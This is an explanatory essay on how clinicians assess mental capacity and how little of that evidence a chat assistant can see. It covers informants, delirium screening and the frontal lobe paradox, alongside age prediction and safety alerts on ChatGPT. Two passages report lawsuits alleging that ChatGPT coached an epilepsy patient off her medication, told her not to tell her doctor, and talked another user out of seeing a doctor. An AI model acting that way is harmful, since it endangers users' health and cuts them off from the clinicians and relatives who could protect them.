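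*DL v A Local Authority* (2012) concerned a man accused of pressing his elderly parents to transfer their house to him and move his mother into a care home. The Court of Appeal confirmed that the High Court can protect adults who have capacity under the Mental Capacity Act but cannot decide freely because of another person's pressure.

Incapacity and pressure from other people need different remedies. If a close relative is pressuring someone, a mistaken finding of incapacity could give that relative control of the decision. The two problems can also occur together, since someone with mild dementia may be easier to frighten or persuade.

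Clinicians try to see a patient alone for at least part of an assessment. A patient may not contradict a husband sitting beside them, and may look to him before answering. He may also answer for them, which hides both what they want and how much they understand. Once he has left, the clinician can repeat the question and see whether the answer changes.

An assistant can ask whether anyone else is present, but whoever controls the keyboard can answer "no". A sudden change of style, a slip from "I" to "she", or reasons that mostly concern somebody else's benefit may suggest that another person is involved. These are weak signs, because people also quote relatives, paste in letters and make generous gifts.

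One advantage of chat is that a person whose partner goes to every medical appointment may be able to write from their own phone late at night and say things they could not say at the clinic. But the partner may later read the conversation.

### When a user starts a new account

A company can lose track of a person's history when they change accounts, even if it tries to prevent this. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote in a letter to a Canadian minister that this person had also used a second account (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI had a system for detecting people who return after a ban, but found the second account only after the person's name became public.

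OpenAI has since described its approach to such cases in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). A ban may extend to the same user's other accounts, and the company may try to detect and stop new ones. Most people who change accounts do so for other reasons, such as a forgotten password, a new email address or the wish for a fresh start, and the service has less reason to look for a link between their accounts.

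When a user has changed accounts, the absence of earlier warning signs is almost worthless as evidence of capacity. Someone who described two manic episodes on an old account may ask from a new one about investing their savings. The assistant cannot distinguish this person from someone who has never been ill, and it has no baseline for judging whether the plan is out of character.

A short history may affect other safeguards too. In Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers opened more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to parents' accounts and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but the parents' accounts received no alerts. The few alerts in the wider testing came from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and the testers concluded that alerts depend on accumulated history. OpenAI told them that accounts must be linked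 for about three hours before alerts work. That could explain some of the missing alerts, but some accounts had been linked for longer.

### Children who present as adults

If a child poses as an adult, the assistant may judge them by what is normal for an adult. Short sentences, poor spelling and a hasty plan could be a worrying change in a 45-year-old accountant but ordinary in an 11-year-old. The assistant may also assume that the user can legally make the decision alone.

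Chatbots can estimate a user's age well when the user reveals it directly. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity in 1,050 experiments. The researchers wrote messages, including the spelling, to match children of different ages and asked the chatbots to estimate the user's age. Estimates were 93 to 99% accurate when the messages stated an age, birthday or school year. When the messages contained only hints, such as a homework question or a favourite television programme, accuracy started at 19% and rose to 42% as the conversation went on.

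The lower figures are more relevant to a child posing as an adult, who would avoid stating their age and might avoid the hints too. The researchers invented the messages, so real children may be harder or easier to recognise. All five companies restricted use by under-13s, but none of the chatbots blocked users they had identified as children.

ChatGPT has a separate system that predicts whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may use the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they are active, how they use the account and how long it has existed. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* also lists the user's stated age. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed users in a version called ChatGPT for Teens if they say they are 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT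 for Teens*, 2026).

Common Sense Media tested this system with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers posing as young teenagers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats. They mentioned puberty, school lockers and needing their parents to drive them places, and sometimes said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies sometimes gave the user's age as 13, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version. Information the chatbot uses in a conversation therefore doesn't necessarily change how the service treats the account. The system considers account history, so it may do better with teenagers who have used the same account for months than it did in a week of testing.

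Few figures on the accuracy of OpenAI's age-prediction system are public. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. That would be about 12 million of the roughly 100 million under-18s who use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. In the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is safer for teens* (2026), the health researcher Ryan McBain noted that the launch materials for the teen version did not include the share of actual teenagers the system identifies.

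There appears to be no published rate for the opposite error, classifying adults as minors. That error could matter a great deal because most users are adults. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18 and that the system identifies 88 of them, in line with the reported 12% miss rate. If it also misclassified 5% of the 900 adults, it would place 45 adults in the teen version, about a third of all users placed there. At 1%, it would misclassify nine adults, about 9% of that group. The 5% and 1% rates are invented, but they show why the reported miss rate alone isn't enough to judge how far to trust a prediction that a user is a minor.

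### What happens to adults classed as minors

Adults whom the system wrongly classifies as minors keep their accounts but get the teen protections, which include limits on graphic violence and on sexual, romantic or violent role-play. OpenAI emails them an invitation to prove their age through a separate company, Persona. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age prediction. If Persona confirms the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections.

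TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* (2026) describes adults who resented being mistaken for teenagers and having to hand over more personal information to correct the error. The age check could also be hard for someone with memory problems or no current identity document, so a user who stays in the teen version is not necessarily under 18.

Verification is also limited as evidence of who is typing now, because a selfie shows only who held the phone when it was taken. OpenAI stops predicting age on an account once its user has verified their age, so if a verified adult later lets a child use the account, the service will probably continue to treat the child as an adult.

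### What a person's age can settle

Age often determines which legal rules apply. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators in California must determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. A New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 also requires operators to check ages. According to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), the law bars features that draw on what a minor said about their health more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This protects minors' privacy, but it also removes history that could help an assistant notice changes in their thinking.

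Knowing a user's age does not show whether they can understand, appreciate, reason and choose. English medical law treats age and capacity separately. Since the *Gillick* case in 1985, a child under 16 has been able to consent to treatment if they have enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what it involves. A court can override a 17-year-old's refusal of life-saving treatment even if the teenager understands the decision, but it cannot override an 18-year-old with capacity who refuses for the same reasons, though the two may have the same abilities.

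The age categories on chat services are also broad. Common Sense Media detected no difference between the answers ChatGPT gave to accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. On a matched set of mental health prompts, the reading level of its answers rose from about eighth grade before the teen version launched to about tenth grade afterwards, well above the level of many 13-year-olds. A child who misunderstands such an answer may be able to understand a simpler one.

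Old age is weak evidence of incapacity, since Sessums and Zembrzuska found that few healthy older people lacked capacity. A prediction that a user is over 18 does not distinguish a healthy 30-year-old from an 85-year-old with a fever.

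## Medical history and people who know the user

If an 85-year-old with a fever seems muddled about a tablet, a doctor will want to know whether the muddle is new. In a capacity assessment, medical history provides a baseline of how the person usually thinks, decides and behaves, so that the assessor can notice a change. It can also show a cause for the person's difficulty in deciding, which the law in England and Wales requires for a finding of incapacity. Some of this history is in medical records, and some comes from collateral informants, meaning people who know the person.

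For *Difficult Capacity Cases* (2022), Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues asked 26 liaison psychiatrists, who see patients on general hospital wards, about the capacity assessments they had found hardest. The psychiatrists, who worked in England, Scotland and New Zealand, described 73 cases. They chose the cases themselves and described them from memory, and the study had no independent check on their conclusions. The study is therefore better evidence of how experienced assessors reach a judgment than of how often they are right.

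### Baseline and cause

One of the 73 cases involved a patient with Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that damages the brain. The patient had been meticulous but began to make reckless decisions about fire safety at home. This change suggested that the patient had lost the capacity to decide where to live. The psychiatrists found it harder to judge patients who had always been impulsive, because their reckless decisions were not a change in behavior.

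The same applies to the person who wants to stop taking an anticoagulant and types "I'd rather take my chances." That is an ordinary remark from someone who has avoided tablets all their life, but the same words are more worrying from someone who has sorted their tablets into a box every Sunday for ten years and last month stopped opening their post.

A change in a person's decision-making still needs an explanation. In *PC v City of York Council* (2013), a woman with a learning disability wanted to live with her husband after his release from prison. The trial judge found that she could not decide whether to live with him and that this inability was significantly related to her disability. The Court of Appeal overturned the finding, holding that the Mental Capacity Act requires the disability to cause the inability. In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), the Supreme Court said that courts should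 first ask whether the person is unable to make the decision, and then whether an impairment is the reason.

Clinicians often use evidence from outside the interview to establish why a patient cannot make a decision. Several psychiatrists told Kane and colleagues that brain scans or neuropsychological tests had helped to explain this. A chat assistant may notice that a user keeps misunderstanding the risk of a stroke, but the reason could be a small stroke, a new sedative, grief or a badly written leaflet. Only some of these causes are impairments of the mind or brain. The causes also call for different responses, since a doctor can change the sedative and the assistant can explain the leaflet.

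### Why a user's own account may not be enough

An assistant can ask about a user's medical history, and many people will answer accurately. But answers tend to be unreliable from the people whose capacity is most in doubt, because an illness that affects their decision can also affect how they describe their history.

Brain damage can leave a person unable to recognise their own impairment, a condition called anosognosia. One woman in the interview study had a brain disease caused by HIV, refused treatment and said she did not have HIV. Her psychiatrist could not easily tell whether she was too impaired to grasp the diagnosis or could not bear to accept it, and looked for clues in her life before the illness. The psychiatrists disagreed about whether denial without brain disease could remove capacity. If asked about medical conditions in a chat, a user like her would probably answer "none",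 and the answer would not look wrong.

Memory loss creates a similar problem. Even an honest man who has left the gas on twice will not mention it if he remembers neither occasion.

Some people know about their difficulties but play them down out of shame or fear of losing something. The psychiatrists worried that patients who badly wanted to go home might minimise the problems they had there. One psychiatrist described a conversation about whether a patient had been drinking old milk. The patient said he had bought more, a nurse had seen the date on the carton, and much of the other information came third-hand from a home help. The psychiatrist eventually contacted community services directly, which took time.

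Hospital doctors can also lack facts about a patient, especially one who comes from another area and has no local records. Unlike a chat assistant, though, they can usually find someone to ask.

### Three cases that turned on history

An elderly patient refused painkillers for religious reasons, and staff wondered whether he had a psychotic illness. The psychiatrist learned that he had been staunchly religious all his life and invited a priest to meet him. The priest thought the refusal fit the patient's faith, and the psychiatrist concluded that the patient had capacity.

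An assistant with only a transcript could not have distinguished this man's lifelong faith from a recent religious delusion, though it could have said that some believers accept pain for religious reasons. Even if he had typed that he had always been devout, someone with a new delusion might have written the same. By presuming capacity, the assistant would still have reached the right answer, but without the evidence that settled the doubt.

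The same presumption would have been wrong for another patient, who went on hunger strike and said he was protesting against persecution in his country of origin. Over several assessments, the psychiatrist examined his history and mental state and found that he had a delusional disorder and so temporarily lacked capacity to refuse food. Staff fed him through a tube and gave him antipsychotic medication. His delusions faded and he began eating again, which supports the view that they had caused the hunger strike.

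In a single chat, this man would have presented a coherent political protest. An assistant could have looked up whether his country persecutes its citizens, but finding that it does would have made the delusion look more like a fact. However, Kane and colleagues do not mention an informant in this case. The psychiatrist seems to have uncovered the delusion mainly through skilled, repeated interviews, so a transcript of them might have been enough to detect it.

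The last patient had chronic pain from an old leg injury and demanded an amputation. His surgeon preferred less drastic treatment but did not rule out amputating. The psychiatrist thought that the man had a paranoid personality disorder and had come to care more about winning the argument than about a good result. But he had behaved this way all his life, so the psychiatrist regarded the decision as his own and judged that he had capacity. The man had the operation and did very well in rehabilitation, partly because he was determined to prove himself right. The good outcome does not show that he had capacity, since a person without it can also make a lucky choice.

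From his messages alone, an AI assistant might have accepted the pain as a sufficient reason and missed the feud, or treated his angry messages about doctors as signs of a new illness. Neither reading would have been quite right, but seeing that required knowing what he was like at 30, which the psychiatrist learned from his history. In similar cases, psychiatrists also asked families whether a decision was in character, and one said that relatives were often upset but not really surprised.

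Relatives' evidence can matter in court as well. In *King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C* (2015), a judge had to decide whether a woman had capacity to refuse kidney dialysis. Her daughters argued strongly that the refusal came from her values and personality. The judge gave their evidence particular weight and found that she had capacity. Their evidence would be hard to dismiss as self-serving, because they stood to lose their mother.

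### How informants' reports compare with patients' own

Researchers have studied informants most thoroughly in dementia. *The value of informant versus individual's complaints of memory impairment in early dementia* (Carr et al., 2000) compared older people's accounts of their own memory with accounts from someone close to them. The informants' accounts better indicated who had early dementia.

In the Informant Questionnaire on Cognitive Decline in the Elderly (IQCODE), a relative or friend compares the person's abilities now with those of ten years ago, on matters such as handling money or finding things that someone has moved. The full version has 26 questions, each scored from 1 (much better) to 5 (much worse), so an average of 3 means no change overall. Doctors can use the result to estimate decline even if nobody tested the person ten years earlier. The AD8, a shorter questionnaire,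 covers eight changes, including poorer judgment and repeating the same stories.

In a Cochrane review that pooled studies of people living in the community (Quinn et al., 2014), the IQCODE questionnaire had a sensitivity for dementia of about 80% and a specificity of about 84%. If 50 of every 1,000 older people have dementia, the questionnaire would identify 40 of them and would also flag 152 of the 950 people without it. Only 40 of the 192 people flagged (21%) would have dementia, and some of those 40 would still be able to make the decision in question.

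Even so, an informant adds evidence that the user cannot easily provide. Anthony Jorm, who developed the IQCODE, concluded in a 2004 review that a person's education and command of the local language do not affect the score, although both can affect how they write in a chat. An assistant could easily present either questionnaire as text, but finding a suitable person to answer it and confirming who they are would be difficult.

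### Relatives who are mistaken or have an interest

Informants can be wrong even when they mean well. Jorm found in a review that IQCODE scores also depend on how depressed or anxious the informant is and how well the two people get on. A son who telephones once a month may miss every lapse that an exhausted carer might notice.

Families may also mistake an unfamiliar way of living for an inability to decide. In the interview study, the parents of a young man with Asperger's syndrome worried about how he managed his money. The psychiatrist thought his approach differed from theirs but did not show a lack of capacity. If his parents had described his spending to an assistant, it would have had only their interpretation.

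Some relatives have a reason to exaggerate a person's impairment. A nephew who expects to inherit a house may describe his aunt as confused when she decides to sell it, and an abusive husband may discredit his wife by saying that she imagines things. Other relatives have a reason to play down impairment, such as a daughter who insists that her father is "sharp as a tack" because he is about to sign a gift to her. A clinician can ask for specific examples, talk to a second relative, check the account against the records and see the patient alone. An assistant that receives a message from someone who claims to be the user's daughter may not know whether the user has a daughter.

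### Linked health records and stored chats

Health records avoid some of these problems because clinicians write them at the time of care and usually have no stake in the user's decision. ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for medical questions, launched in January 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. At that point, users in the United States could link their medical records to it.

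A linked medical record can help explain why a user seems confused. If it shows a urinary infection or a new sedative, the assistant has a specific reason to suggest calling a doctor that day. The base rate of incapacity also varies with diagnosis, as Brown and colleagues found in London psychiatric records.

A medical record describes the patient at the time it was written. A 2024 diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment does not show whether the user can explain their anticoagulant today. A list of medicines shows what a doctor prescribed, but the patient may have stopped taking some of them. Records also rarely describe everyday decisions and attitudes, such as how a person has handled money or whether they have always distrusted doctors.

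An assistant that has a user's medical records may still use them badly. Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that a man named Scott uploaded his records, including X-rays and laboratory results, to ChatGPT. According to the complaint, the chatbot diagnosed a nervous system disorder, designed a recovery plan and convinced him that seeing a doctor was unnecessary and could even kill him, although his family had been urging him to seek care. If the allegations are true, the chatbot had test results but no independent account of how he was coping, which his relatives could have given.

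Stored chats can provide a different kind of baseline because they preserve a user's earlier views and reasons in the user's own words, which a relative may misremember. If someone has written for two years that they dread a stroke and now says strokes don't worry them, the assistant can ask what changed. However, the chats record only what the user chose to discuss. They may also reflect the assistant's influence, because a person who talks to a chatbot every day may gradually adopt its suggestions. A sister who knew the user before the chats began has a baseline that the chatbot did not influence.

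### The death of Bowen Wan

On 27 October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over her death. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT, running the GPT-4o model, gave her a plan to cut her daily dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure medicine, from 400 milligrams to zero in about 25 days. She died in February 2026, and the complaint says the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (IBTimes UK's *'Don't Tell Your Doctor'* gives more detail on these claims). No court has ruled on the allegations, and The National Law Review notes that studies of overly agreeable chatbots do not establish what caused her death. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT.

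Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026) reports that The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT. The Times investigation, reprinted in The Indian Express as *When ChatGPT’s medical advice led to tragedy*, lets readers compare what her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, could know with what the chat reportedly contained.

| Information | Her neurologist | ChatGPT |
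|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy and past treatment | Medical records and experience of treating her | Whatever she wrote about them |
| Lamotrigine dose | The prescribed 400 mg a day | The prescribed dose and the plan to reduce it |
| Reasons for reducing it | Not discussed with him | Slow speech and thinking, coming job interviews and an immigration deadline |
| Symptoms while reducing it | Only what she chose to report | Her descriptions of confusion, lost time and an apparent seizure |
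| Amount of the drug in her blood | Measurable with a blood test | No measurement |

The neurologist knew the history that made the plan dangerous. Wan's earlier medicine had stopped working after more than a decade, and she then sometimes had more than one seizure a day. A higher dose of a new drug had since reduced them to a few a month. Poolos told the Times that he would not have considered taking her off a drug that was clearly working. Patients who come off a seizure medicine reduce it over months while doctors watch for seizures.

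But Wan's medical record was missing the most urgent fact, that she was taking less than the prescribed dose. She did not consult Poolos about the reduction, and the complaint alleges that ChatGPT told her not to mention it before another medical appointment. She also declined a blood test that could have revealed it. An assistant linked to her records would have seen the prescribed dose but would have needed the chat to learn about the reduction. She had also taken less than prescribed in 2025, when she cut a 5-milligram antidepressant tablet prescribed by Poolos into four with ChatGPT's encouragement.

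ChatGPT, by contrast, had a lot of current information. Wan expressed concern about the reduction at least 158 times, according to the Times. When she described confusion while reading and finding herself in bed with no memory of going there, the chatbot reportedly told her these were signs that her brain was adjusting. More history might have made the danger clearer, but the main allegation is that ChatGPT responded badly to warnings it already had.

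Her father knew part of her baseline that neither she nor ChatGPT knew. Early in February, he was on the phone with her when she went silent. He knew roughly how long her seizures usually lasted, and this one seemed longer. She told ChatGPT about the call the next day, remembering that she had heard his voice but struggled to follow it. People who have just had a seizure can't reliably say how long it lasted, so his account would have added information that she might not have been able to give even if questioned carefully. He also knew that she had adjusted her medicines before, and he thought this drug was helping.

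None of this establishes that Wan lacked capacity. She gave reasons for wanting a lower dose and repeatedly worried about the risks. If she underestimated those risks because a chatbot told her that her symptoms were harmless, English law would attribute the mistake to bad information rather than to an impairment. Confusion during or after a seizure could have affected some of her decisions, but the published accounts describe no assessment of her capacity.

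### Alerts to a named contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (7 May 2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user name one other adult, such as a relative or friend, as a contact. That person has a week to accept the invitation. If automated systems detect that the user may be discussing self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the conversation and decides whether to send an alert. OpenAI aims to finish this review within an hour.

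The contact receives an alert that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, with a request to check on the user. The alert includes none of the chat, to protect the user's privacy. The feature may bring help to a user, but OpenAI does not describe any way for the contact to reply with information such as "she stopped sleeping on Tuesday" or "he has always talked like this", so it doesn't give the assistant a collateral informant.

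The alert feature also covers only self-harm. A user giving away their savings during a manic episode would not trigger an alert unless they also wrote about harming themselves. Wan died three months before the feature appeared, and it might not have helped her, because she said her aim was to speak more fluently in job interviews.

A future version could let contacts send information back. Users could choose the contact while they were well and agree in advance to what that person might say, which would be safer than accepting messages from anyone who claimed to be family. But the contact could still be mistaken or controlling. Users can currently remove their contact at any time, which protects someone who has named an abusive partner but also lets someone who has become paranoid remove the sister who would have noticed the change.

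## Behaviour, and the gap between saying and doing

A relative can describe how a person has been behaving, but a clinician also sees some of that behaviour directly. Before asking about an anticoagulant, a doctor may notice that the patient walked in unsteadily, needed the first question repeated or had buttoned their coat wrongly.

### What an assessor sees and hears

Doctors check alertness early because they can't test the rest of a person's thinking unless the person is awake enough to take part. *The neuropsychology of delirium* relates a person's level of arousal to how much stimulation they need to stay awake and attentive. A patient who drifts off between questions may have delirium, low blood sugar or too much sedative in their blood. A patient who is awake but keeps losing track of a simple task has poor attention, which is typical of delirium but also occurs with mania, pain and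 anxiety.

Slow movements and delayed answers can be signs of severe depression or Parkinson's disease. Pacing and fidgeting may come from mania, drug withdrawal or a side effect of antipsychotic medicines. Slurred speech can be a sign of alcohol or sedative use, or of a stroke, which is an emergency. Pauses may mean that a person with dementia is searching for a word, or that someone with psychosis is listening to a voice. Some people with schizophrenia or a brain injury show emotions that do not match their words, such as laughing while describing a death, though people also laugh because they are nervous.

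An assessor may also smell alcohol or notice dirty clothes, weight loss or an untreated wound. Self-neglect can be a sign of dementia, depression or psychosis, but poverty can look much the same. None of these signs establishes incapacity, but they help the assessor decide what to look into. An assistant can't observe most of them in a text chat. A drunk user may make more typing errors, but the phone may correct them before the assistant receives the message.

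### Delirium as an example

Delirium is a sudden disturbance of alertness, attention and thinking, usually due to an illness, an operation or a drug. It can leave someone unable to make a decision they could have made the day before. *Delirium detection in older acute medical inpatients* (Shenkin, Fox and colleagues, 2019) reports that delirium affects at least 15% of hospital inpatients, and that staff in emergency departments and general wards miss at least two thirds of cases.

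The 4AT is a two-minute screening test for delirium that staff can use without special training. It has four items, and a score of 4 or more out of 12 suggests delirium. In *Diagnostic test accuracies of 4AT items are consistent*, Hogan, Cheston and colleagues (2026) estimated the accuracy of each item from 2,468 assessments of 396 older people in hospital. They worked out the scores from similar tests because staff had not used the 4AT itself.

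| 4AT item | How staff assess it | Points | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alertness | Watching the patient | 0 or 4 | 70% in one group, 4% in the other | 85% and 100% |
| Orientation | Asking for age, date of birth, place and year | 0 to 2 | 92% | 62% |
| Attention | Asking for the months of the year backwards | 0 to 2 | 67% | 73% |
| Sudden change or fluctuation | Notes or an informant | 0 or 4 | 60% | 94% |

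The alertness figures differ so much because one of the two groups used stricter grading, so an average would mean little. The figures for the last item cover only fluctuation, because the researchers had no separate record of sudden change.

A chat assistant could ask the orientation and attention questions, but the answers alone would establish little. A patient scores 2 for getting two or more orientation questions wrong, and 1 for trying to recite the months backwards but getting through fewer than seven. A user could therefore fail both tests and score only 3, which is below the threshold. Staff add another point if a patient is too drowsy or unwell to attempt the months, but an assistant cannot tell such a patient from a user who has put the phone down.

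In Hogan and colleagues' data, wrong answers about orientation had a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 for delirium (0.92 ÷ 0.38), compared with about 10 for fluctuation (0.60 ÷ 0.06). The orientation questions were even less specific among the third of patients with the poorest thinking before admission, flagging 63% of their assessments without delirium. An earlier study of 234 older patients, *Validation of the 4AT, a new instrument for rapid delirium screening*, also found that the two question items mainly helped catch cases, while alertness and fluctuation helped avoid false alarms.

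In hospital, correct answers about orientation had a likelihood ratio of about 0.13 for delirium, making it much less likely. They are weaker evidence in a chat, because the user can check the date and year on their phone.

Tests can also differ in how they score missing answers. Shenkin and colleagues compared the 4AT with the Confusion Assessment Method, another common test, in 785 patients aged 70 or over. The 4AT detected 76% of delirium cases with a specificity of 94%, while the Confusion Assessment Method detected 40% with a specificity of 100%. If a patient could not speak or write, the researchers scored disorganised thinking as absent on the Confusion Assessment Method, whereas the 4AT gives points to patients who are too unwell to test. That may explain some of the difference in sensitivity. An assistant that judges only what users type similarly misses the drowsiest people, because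 they type nothing.

### People who know what to do but do not do it

Some people are alert, attentive and articulate throughout an interview but cannot manage everyday life. In the knowing-doing gap, a person can describe the right action but fails to carry it out. Clinicians also call this the frontal lobe paradox because they have described it mainly in people with damage to the frontal lobes, which help plan and control behaviour. *Decisions Decisions Decisions* (Ryan Morgan, 2020) traces the idea of a dissociation between knowing and doing to 1964.

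The best-known patient is EVR, an accountant. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) describe him as prudent and responsible until the age of 35, when surgery for a brain tumour damaged the lower middle part of both frontal lobes. Afterwards, his IQ was still above 130 and he scored highly on tests such as verbal fluency. But *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports that he could no longer do his job adequately and that even fairly simple tasks took him hours.

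In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient who could spend hours choosing a restaurant. He compared menus and seating plans, drove to each place to see how busy it was, and still could not decide. In a chat, the same comparison might look like unusually careful reasoning. When Jeffrey Saver and Damasio later gave him social problems to solve in words, he suggested responses and predicted their consequences about as well as healthy people.

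In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991), the neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess tested this kind of difficulty in three people with injuries to the front of the brain. All three scored well on perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on various other tests of frontal lobe function. But all three had severe difficulties with two tests that required them to carry out several fairly simple tasks over 15 to 30 minutes. They typically spent too long on one task.

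One of these tests, the Six Elements Test, gives people six tasks and too little time to finish them. They have to attempt all six and follow rules about the order, but nobody tells them when to switch. *Personally salient, emotionally negative task contexts provoke goal neglect in depression* reports that patients with frontal lobe damage could say they were supposed to switch tasks, but were less likely than healthy people to do it and more likely to break the rules. The other test, the Multiple Errands Test, has people carry out a list of errands.

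To do well on such tests, a person has to:

1. understand the instructions and make a plan;
2. keep the plan while busy with something else;
3. remember to act on it at the right moment without a reminder;
4. stop the current task and start the next.

Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients could not bring an earlier intention back to mind after a delay unless something in front of them prompted it. *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* summarises a study that supports the idea that someone can make a plan but fail to follow it. People with damage to the left frontal lobe did badly on a version of the Six Elements Test because they broke its rules, not because they planned badly.

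Suppose a user with this kind of injury decides to keep taking an anticoagulant. They write that they will take it every evening, have regular blood tests and ring the clinic about any unusual bleeding. The plan is sound, and they could answer a dozen questions about it sensibly, but each question also reminds them of the plan. When the tablet is due in the evening, there may be nothing to remind them to take it.

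Office tests have the same weakness as the chat. According to *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*, standardised tests rarely require people to organise their own behaviour for more than a few minutes or to manage competing tasks.

### What a well-reasoned message is worth

Frontal lobe damage can leave language and verbal reasoning intact, so people may hide their difficulties without meaning to. They may also underestimate how much help they need. If people with a gap between what they say and what they do explain their choices as well as people without one, a good explanation has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it does not help to tell the two groups apart. It can still be evidence against other problems, such as advanced dementia, which would probably have made the explanation harder to write.

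Failing to carry out a plan does not establish incapacity either. Arrieta Valero (2019), in *Autonomies in Interaction*, distinguishes the ability to make a decision from the ability to carry it out, and argues that a patient can have trouble with only one of them. Patients in developed countries follow long-term treatment only about half the time on average. Most of these patients have no frontal lobe damage, so a few missed tablets are almost no evidence about capacity.

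Under the Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales, capacity depends on whether a person can make a decision at the "material time". Cameron and Codling, in *When mental capacity assessments must delve beneath what people say*, argue that professionals often take this to mean only the time of the interview, when some assessments also need to cover whether the person can carry the decision through. Someone may weigh the risks well in a quiet office but be unable to use the same information when they have to act on it.

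*Executive function practice guidance*, written for practitioners in England, suggests that repeated decisions that look unwise could be evidence of impaired planning and control. The person may also be unable to explain afterwards why they didn't do what they said they would, or say they cannot remember why they changed their mind. An assessor would have better grounds for concern if someone with a known brain injury repeatedly made sound plans, failed to follow them and did not recognise the pattern. Failing to recognise it could be a problem with appreciation.

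### How strong the evidence for the gap is

In 2021, Newstead and colleagues searched for research on the knowing-doing gap. They screened 20,537 results and found only 28 relevant documents, including news articles and a briefing for Members of Parliament. Half of the 22 academic texts were well over 30 years old, and six of the seven case studies were from before 2000. Apart from the two texts that introduced the terms, only two academic works named the paradox or the dissociation, and both were position articles, which argue for a view without presenting new data.

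Many of the newer documents also relied on one another. The parliamentary briefing and three of the four news articles about the paradox drew on the same 2018 position article by Melanie George and Sam Gilbert. Several position articles cited earlier position articles, sometimes by the same authors. Counting these publications as separate evidence would therefore overestimate how much research there is.

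The review may have missed relevant work because its search used terms such as "frontal lobe paradox" and "dysexecutive syndrome" but not the names of the Six Elements or Multiple Errands tests. Interest has continued, and Marram (2026), in *The frontal lobe paradox field guide*, credits George and Gilbert's article as a foundation. The main gap in the evidence is prevalence. EVR and the patients tested by Shallice and Burgess are good evidence that the problem exists, but they cannot show what share of people with frontal lobe damage have it, let alone what share of chat users do.

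Newstead and colleagues do not dispute that ordinary tests miss some difficulties. Neuropsychologists at the British Psychological Society have asked for capacity assessments to include evidence of how people manage important everyday tasks, including reports from occupational therapists and relatives. Elkana (2024), in *Navigating the “frontal lobe paradox”*, proposes watching people do such tasks. In one, a clinician asks for a cup of coffee and sees whether the person finds the kitchen, boils the water and keeps going without prompts. Elkana presents these tasks as ideas for further research, and nobody had validated them when the article appeared. Another of the tasks, planning a dinner party on a budget, could be done in a chat, but the user would not have to carry out the plan.

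### Assessment by video, telephone and in writing

Doctors assessed some patients remotely before the COVID-19 pandemic made this practice more common. Studies of these assessments help show what information each channel preserves, though most are about dementia rather than capacity.

The medical research organisation Cochrane has published three relevant reviews. *Accuracy of telehealth assessment for diagnosing dementia and mild cognitive impairment* (2021) compared specialists' diagnoses by video with diagnoses made in person. *How accurate are remote, virtual assessments at diagnosing dementia?* (2022) covers memory and thinking tests by telephone or video. *How accurate are cognitive assessment tools, that are completed by people themselves* (2024) covers written and electronic tests and is the closest of the three to typed chat. *The role of telehealth models, including teleneuropsychology,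 in assessing decision-making capacity* (Kuruvilla, Blazely and colleagues, 2026) addresses capacity itself and reviews studies of older people with cognitive impairments.

| Assessment | Comparison | Result | Amount of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia diagnosis by video | Diagnosis in person | Sensitivity 80 to 100%, specificity 80 to 100% | 3 studies, 136 people |
| Cognitive tests, mostly by telephone | Clinical diagnosis of dementia | Sensitivity 26 to 100%, specificity 65 to 100% | 7 studies, 756 people |
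| Tests people complete themselves | Clinical diagnosis of dementia | Sensitivity 55 to 100%, specificity 45 to 100% | 11 studies, 2,303 people |
| Capacity judgments by video | Judgments in person | Agreement varied with the decision | 1 study |

The studies used different tests and different groups of people, and the ranges overlap, so the table can't be used to rank the channels. The video results also depended heavily on help at the patient's end. Only one of the three studies of dementia diagnosis, with 16 participants, used video appointments that included no face-to-face assessment.

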